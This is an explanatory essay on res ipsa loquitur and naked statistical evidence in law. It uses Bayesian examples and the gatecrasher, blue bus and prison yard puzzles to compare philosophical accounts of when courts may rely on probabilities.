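During the argument, Pollock remarked that there are cases of which one may say *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". According to *The Law of Falling Objects* (2007), nearly all commentators regard this as the first use of the phrase in the law of negligence. It became the name of a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident. Plaintiff Magazine's *Applying res ipsa loquitur to premises liability fire cases* lists three conditions, which the California Supreme Court set out in 1944:

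- the accident is of a kind that ordinarily does not happen unless somebody was negligent;
- something under the defendant's exclusive control caused it;
- the injured person did not voluntarily contribute to it.

The first condition concerns whether anyone was negligent, and the other two connect the negligence to the defendant. *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a student handout from Lewis & Clark Law School, treats these as separate inferences, because an accident may be good evidence that somebody was careless but poor evidence of who it was.

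When the conditions are met, the jury in most American states may infer negligence but does not have to. In California, the law presumes negligence until the defendant produces evidence against it. The jury then weighs the evidence without regard to the presumption, as Justia's *CACI No. 417. Special Doctrines* explains.

### Rare accidents and careless ones

The first condition is easy to misread. Kaye (1979), in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*, compares two Oregon Supreme Court cases. In *Brannon v. Wood* (1968), a man was paralysed from the waist down after an operation to remove a tumour. The court refused to apply the doctrine, explaining that the test was whether negligence is ordinarily the cause when such an injury happens, not whether the injury is rare. In *Dacus v. Miller* (1971), an ear operation left a patient's face partly paralysed, and an expert testified that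 this does not ordinarily occur if the surgeon takes due care. The court accepted the testimony as enough to infer negligence.

The expert in *Dacus* had said only that the injury was rare when surgeons were careful, which is not enough to show that carelessness was probable. Suppose that surgeons are careless in 1 per cent of operations, and that a certain accident happens once in 1,000 careless operations and once in 10,000 careful ones. Out of 10 million operations, the 100,000 careless ones lead to 100 accidents and the 9.9 million careful ones lead to 990. So only 100 of the 1,090 accidents, about 9 per cent, involve carelessness, even though the accident is rare when surgeons are careful.

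By Bayes' rule, negligence becomes more probable than not only if

P(accident | negligence) / P(accident | care) > P(care) / P(negligence)

which here means that carelessness would have to make the accident more than 99 times as likely, instead of only ten times. Falling barrels may well pass this test. If a barrel falls once in 1,000 careless handlings but only once in a million careful ones, and workers are again careless 1 per cent of the time, negligence is 91 per cent probable when one falls.

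Jurors seldom know such figures, but Kaye thinks the doctrine would work better if courts asked whether the accident is *much* more likely with negligence than without it. For medical accidents, jurors may need an expert to tell them whether it is. The New York State Unified Court System's *Res Ipsa Loquitor* quotes a ruling that expert testimony can help a jury "bridge the gap" between its knowledge and physicians'.

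### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

The doctrine of res ipsa loquitur allows a court to find someone liable based on a generalisation about accidents. Twerski (2009), in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, notes that the defendant can then win only by showing that the generalisation should not apply to the case. But most people reject some other generalisations as a basis for liability, even when those generalisations make wrongdoing more likely than not.

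The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes the best-known examples. In one that L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The organisers pick a spectator at random and sue him for the entrance fee. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1 per cent.

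In a civil case, the person suing normally only has to show that the claim is more probable than not, so the organisers should apparently win. By the same reasoning, they should win against every spectator, and so collect the fee again from the 499 who paid.

The other example goes back to Laurence Tribe (1971). A bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind and the only witness. Blue Bus owns 80 per cent of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest. If nothing else is known, the probability that a Blue Bus vehicle hit her is 80 per cent, but most people think she should not win a case against Blue Bus on this figure alone. Lawyers call such a figure *naked statistical evidence*, because it describes a group and nothing more specific links the defendant to the act.

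In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells compared how jurors responded to evidence of an 80 per cent chance that the defendant had committed an act and to 80 per cent reliable evidence that he had committed it. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) reports that jurors thought the defendant about equally likely to have committed the act in both cases, but were much less willing to find him liable in the first. Later experiments replicated this result, which became known as the *Wells effect*.

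Wells suggested that people look for evidence that would have to be wrong if the defendant had not done it. If a red bus hit Mrs Brown, a witness who says it was blue is mistaken, but it is still true that Blue Bus owns 80 per cent of the buses.

In Bayes' rule, the fleet sizes give a base rate, whereas a witness adds a likelihood ratio. Some legal scholars have therefore proposed that courts should consider the evidence's likelihood ratio instead of the final probability. They argue that this ratio is 1 for the rodeo figures, because the organisers could present the same figures against any spectator, whether or not he had paid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Dahlman replies that the ratio is well above 1 under plausible assumptions. For example, someone who expected nearly everybody to pay would become more suspicious of each spectator after learning that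 501 had not.

### What a statistic might lack

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal link to the fact in dispute. A witness who reports a blue bus normally does so because the bus was blue, so if the court relies on her report and correctly finds Blue Bus liable, it is not right by luck. Blue Bus's share of the town's traffic has no such link to the collision, so a correct verdict based on it would be lucky.

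The court cannot observe the causal link on which Thomson's account depends. If the witness was mistaken, something other than a blue bus caused her testimony. A court that knows she is right 80 per cent of the time can conclude only that the link is 80 per cent likely to exist. Thomson describes a real difference between the two kinds of evidence, but she still has to explain why a probable link is better than a probable fact.

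David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) start from *sensitivity*. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the defendant not done what he is accused of. With Cohen's figures, one more payment would bring the probability that a given spectator gatecrashed down to exactly one half, and the organisers would lose. But suppose only 100 of the 1,000 spectators paid. If one of the gatecrashers had paid, the probability would have fallen only from 90 to 89.9 per cent, and the organisers would still have won against him.

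Enoch and his co-authors argue that courts should care about sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. A spectator who knows that the organisers will win in court whether or not he pays has no reason to pay. If the organisers need a witness who saw him climb the fence, he can avoid being sued by buying a ticket.

This explanation fits the rodeo case better than the bus case. Suppose there are 100 accidents a year without a useful witness, each causing €10,000 of harm, and Blue Bus causes 80 of them and Red Bus the other 20. If the courts always blame Blue Bus, it pays €1 million a year. Each accident it prevents saves it €10,000, the same amount it would save if the courts could always identify the right company. So the rule gives Blue Bus the right incentive to drive safely, though it also makes Blue Bus pay €200,000 a year for Red Bus's accidents. Red Bus pays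 nothing, so it has no reason to be careful.

In Martin Smith's theory of *normic support*, evidence supports a conclusion if the conclusion's being false would need explaining. If a witness says that the bus was blue but it was red, something must have gone wrong. She may have lied, or the street lighting may have changed how the colour looked. If a court concludes from the size of the fleets that the bus was blue but it was red, there is nothing to explain, since one bus in five is red. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog compares this second mistake to losing a gamble. Smith thinks a court should find somebody liable only if an error would need explaining, as the witness's would.

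But errors that have an explanation can still be common. If witnesses misjudge the colours of buses one time in three, a court that relies on them will make more mistakes than one that relies on an 80 per cent share of the traffic. Errors that need no explanation can also be very rare, as with DNA evidence. In a *cold hit*, investigators find a suspect by searching a database for a profile that matches a trace from the crime scene, and they may have almost no other evidence. A coincidental match would be extraordinarily unlikely, but it would need no explanation beyond chance, so Smith treats cold hits like other naked statistics. In 2008, however, a Missouri appeal court considered a case in which the chance that someone else was the source was put at one in a quintillion (a 1 followed by 18 zeros). It held that DNA evidence that strong can support a guilty verdict if the material was not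 of a kind, or in a place, that casual contact would explain.

Sarah Moss (2018) keeps probability in the standard of proof but adds a requirement of knowledge. In a civil case, she argues, jurors must know that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable. In a criminal case, they must know that he is extremely likely to be guilty, or simply know that he is guilty. She holds that jurors do not even know that the spectator *probably* failed to pay, because they have not ruled out that he is an exception to the crowd's statistics.

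The organisers do seem to know that he probably hadn't paid. They picked him at random from a crowd in which most people hadn't, and an even-odds bet that he had paid would be a bad one. If the mere possibility of an exception prevents knowledge, it is also unclear why jurors may trust a witness, since witnesses are usually right but this one could be wrong. Moss therefore needs an independent account of which exceptions jurors have to rule out.

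### The case for relying on probability

Defenders of probability as the standard, often called *legal probabilists*, can point to the number of wrong verdicts. Suppose 1,000 people have accidents like Mrs Brown's. If the courts always find Blue Bus liable, they get about 200 cases wrong, and if they never do, they get about 800 wrong. In a town where the two companies were the same size, courts that relied on witnesses who were right 70 per cent of the time would get about 300 of 1,000 cases wrong. A legal system that accepts these witnesses but rejects the fleet figures relies on the less accurate evidence.

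David Papineau considers this preference an unwarranted bias and argues that a concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistics. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) likewise argues that statistics alone should be enough for a civil ruling or a criminal conviction. In *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Daniel Shaviro offers a reason why people might feel otherwise. He suggests that the two kinds of evidence may differ only in how openly they show the risk of error. A statistic comes with its error rate, whereas jurors rarely hear how often similar witnesses are wrong.

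Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan (2019) question how much the examples prove. People may judge statistical evidence differently in realistic cases, where there is nearly always something else to find out. A real Mrs Brown could ask for the companies' timetables, repair records and drivers' statements. If she brings none of these, their absence is evidence too, as Kaye's work on *res ipsa loquitur* shows. Suppose the probability that she would have no further evidence is 100 per cent if a red bus hit her and 20 per cent if a blue bus did. The odds in favour of Blue Bus being responsible then fall from 4 to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, a probability of 44 per cent, so she should lose by the ordinary standard.

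Byrne's silence did not count against him in this way because he had no way to find out what had happened in the warehouse. The same is true of the rodeo organisers, since nobody could have produced better evidence about an individual spectator. Kaye's reasoning therefore explains why Mrs Brown should lose but does little to answer Cohen's example. A probabilist can still answer that 50.1 per cent is barely enough, that the law might sensibly demand more, or that the organisers should win.

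Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, objects to theories that apply the standards of an individual inquirer to courts. Someone who wonders privately whether the spectator paid can settle for "probably not", but a court must find him liable or not liable, and either verdict may be wrong. This weakens the argument that courts should ignore statistics on the grounds that they do not give knowledge, although it does not show that courts should treat every statistic like witness testimony.

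The disagreement may also matter less to lawyers than philosophers tend to assume. In *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, Allen and Smiciklas (2022) deny that American law is generally averse to statistical proof.

### Not knowing how and not knowing who

The theories disagree more about cases where the act is known but the culprit is not than about cases like Byrne's, where the defendant is known but the careless act is not. In Charles Nesson's 1979 example of an unknown culprit, 99 of 100 prisoners exercising in a yard attack and kill a guard. The other prisoner takes no part, but nobody can tell which one he was. The prosecutor charges a prisoner picked at random, so the probability that he is guilty is 99 per cent.

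The table shows what each view seems to imply.

| View | The barrel: how is unknown | The prison yard: who is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability is enough | Liable if negligence is more probable than not | Guilty, unless the criminal standard is above 99% |
| Thomson: causal link | Liable, because carelessness would have caused the fall | Not guilty, because the count has no link to what this man did |
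| Enoch, Spectre and Fisher: sensitivity | Liable, because careful workers would hardly ever drop a barrel | Not guilty, because the case against him would be almost the same if he had stayed out |
| Smith: normic support | Liable, because a fall despite due care would need explaining | Not guilty, because one man stayed out and it could have been him |
| Moss: knowledge | Liable if jurors can rule out the innocent explanations | Not guilty, because jurors cannot rule out that he is the exception |

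The surgical example shows that sensitivity cannot replace probability. If a surgeon has been careless and an accident follows, it almost certainly would not have happened had he been careful. The accident is sensitive evidence of carelessness, yet 91 per cent of the surgeons who have such accidents were careful. The mistake in *Dacus* was in effect to accept sensitive evidence without checking how probable it made the wrongdoing. The rodeo organisers can show that wrongdoing is probable, but their evidence is not sensitive to it. Anyone who adopts the account of Enoch and his co-authors needs to require both sensitivity and a high probability.

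Some real cases fall between the barrel and prison yard cases. In *Ybarra v. Spangard*, the 1944 case in which the California court listed its three conditions, a patient was injured while unconscious during an operation. He could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, or how. The court allowed him to use *res ipsa loquitur* against everyone who had been in charge of him, so they would have to explain what they had done. This is a good way to get information from people who have it, but it can be harsh on a nurse who saw nothing and has nothing to explain.

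Courts could also divide the liability. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed cancer because of a drug that several companies had sold, and she could not show which of them had made the doses in question. The California Supreme Court allowed her to claim damages from the companies in proportion to their market shares. If courts did this with the buses, Blue Bus would pay €800,000 a year and Red Bus €200,000, which equals the harm each causes. But Red Bus would save only €2,000 by preventing an accident that does €10,000 of damage, because Blue Bus would get the rest of the benefit. The companies would be in the same position as team members who share their output. The defendants' conduct also differs, since every company in *Sindell* had sold the drug but only one bus company hit Mrs Brown.

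Neither solution works in the prison yard case. Requiring every prisoner to prove his innocence would put that burden on the one innocent man, whose only witnesses may be the men who killed the guard. A court also cannot divide punishment the way it divides damages. If it gave all 100 prisoners 99 per cent of the usual term, it would knowingly punish an innocent man. A probabilist who would convict any one prisoner at 99 per cent has to explain why the court should not convict all 100 in separate trials, which would also punish the innocent man.

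People who don't have to judge a particular person have more options. The rodeo organisers can check tickets next time, and the prison can put more guards in the yard. These measures depend only on how many people broke the rule, so nobody has to decide whether a particular spectator or prisoner did.
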